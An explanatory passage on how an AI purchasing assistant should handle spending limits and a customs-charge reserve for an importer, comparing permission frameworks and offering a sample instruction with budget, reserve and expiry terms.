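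| Claude's constitution | Depends on judgment | Consider unstated wishes and pause before serious, irreversible steps |
| Intent mandate | Yes, if the report fits the description | None, unless she added a condition |
| Cart mandate | Only once she has signed | None, though she sees the price before signing |
| Concordat with a $300 budget | Yes | None, unless she took the reserve out first |
| Restatement, for a human agent | Doubtful once he knows about the charges | Tell her before paying |
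| AI AGENT Act | Not in force when Luitel wrote | None in the provisions he describes |

The cap allows a $280 purchase whether the account holds $280 or $28,000, because it limits only what the assistant may spend. Deciding how much to keep requires knowing how much would be left and what that money may have to pay for. A cap on each purchase also doesn't limit total spending, so an assistant with a larger account could buy ten $280 reports without exceeding it.

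The more general rules favour asking. She might prefer the full report, perhaps because no shipments are due this month, so the assistant shouldn't decide for her while there is time to ask. It could write: "The full report would leave nothing for customs charges, and the shorter one would leave $160. Which would you like?" If she doesn't answer by Friday, it should buy the shorter report, since $160 would cover the largest charge so far.

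But general rules help only if the assistant notices the problem. If it never looks at past payments, it has no reason to think buying the full report could cause a bad surprise.

### A sample instruction

The importer could deal with this case in advance:

> You may spend up to $300 per purchase and $600 in total on market research. Keep $150 in the account for customs charges, which you may pay without asking. Ask me before any other purchase that would take the balance below $150. If I don't reply in time, choose an option that leaves the $150 in place. This permission ends on 31 March 2027. Before then, ask me whether I still need the reserve.

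With $280 left, the assistant would now have to ask before buying the full report, but not the shorter one. If a $90 customs charge arrived after it had bought the shorter report, it could pay at once, leaving $70. It would then have to ask before any other purchase until she topped up the account.

She can use the methods for calculating a reserve to choose the $150, and the assistant shouldn't add its own margin. Because she has said what the money is for, the assistant knows when to use it. The end date keeps the assistant from relying on an old permission, and the last sentence prompts her to release money she no longer needs. If she were protecting credits that expired on 31 March, the reserve should end early enough to leave time to use them.

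In the record that OpenAI suggested in 2025, the $600 would go under maximum cost and 31 March under latest time. It has no field for a reserve, so the $150 would have to go in the free-text details. Software can easily enforce the cost and time limits, but the reserve would depend on the model reading and following a sentence. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes one way to add protection. Users of dots, the company's always-on agents, can write Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before an agent acts.

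The importer could instead move the $150 to an account the assistant can't use. This would protect the reserve even if the assistant ignored her instruction, but she would have to pay the customs charges herself. If a charge arrived while she was on a long flight, her goods would stay at the port until she landed.
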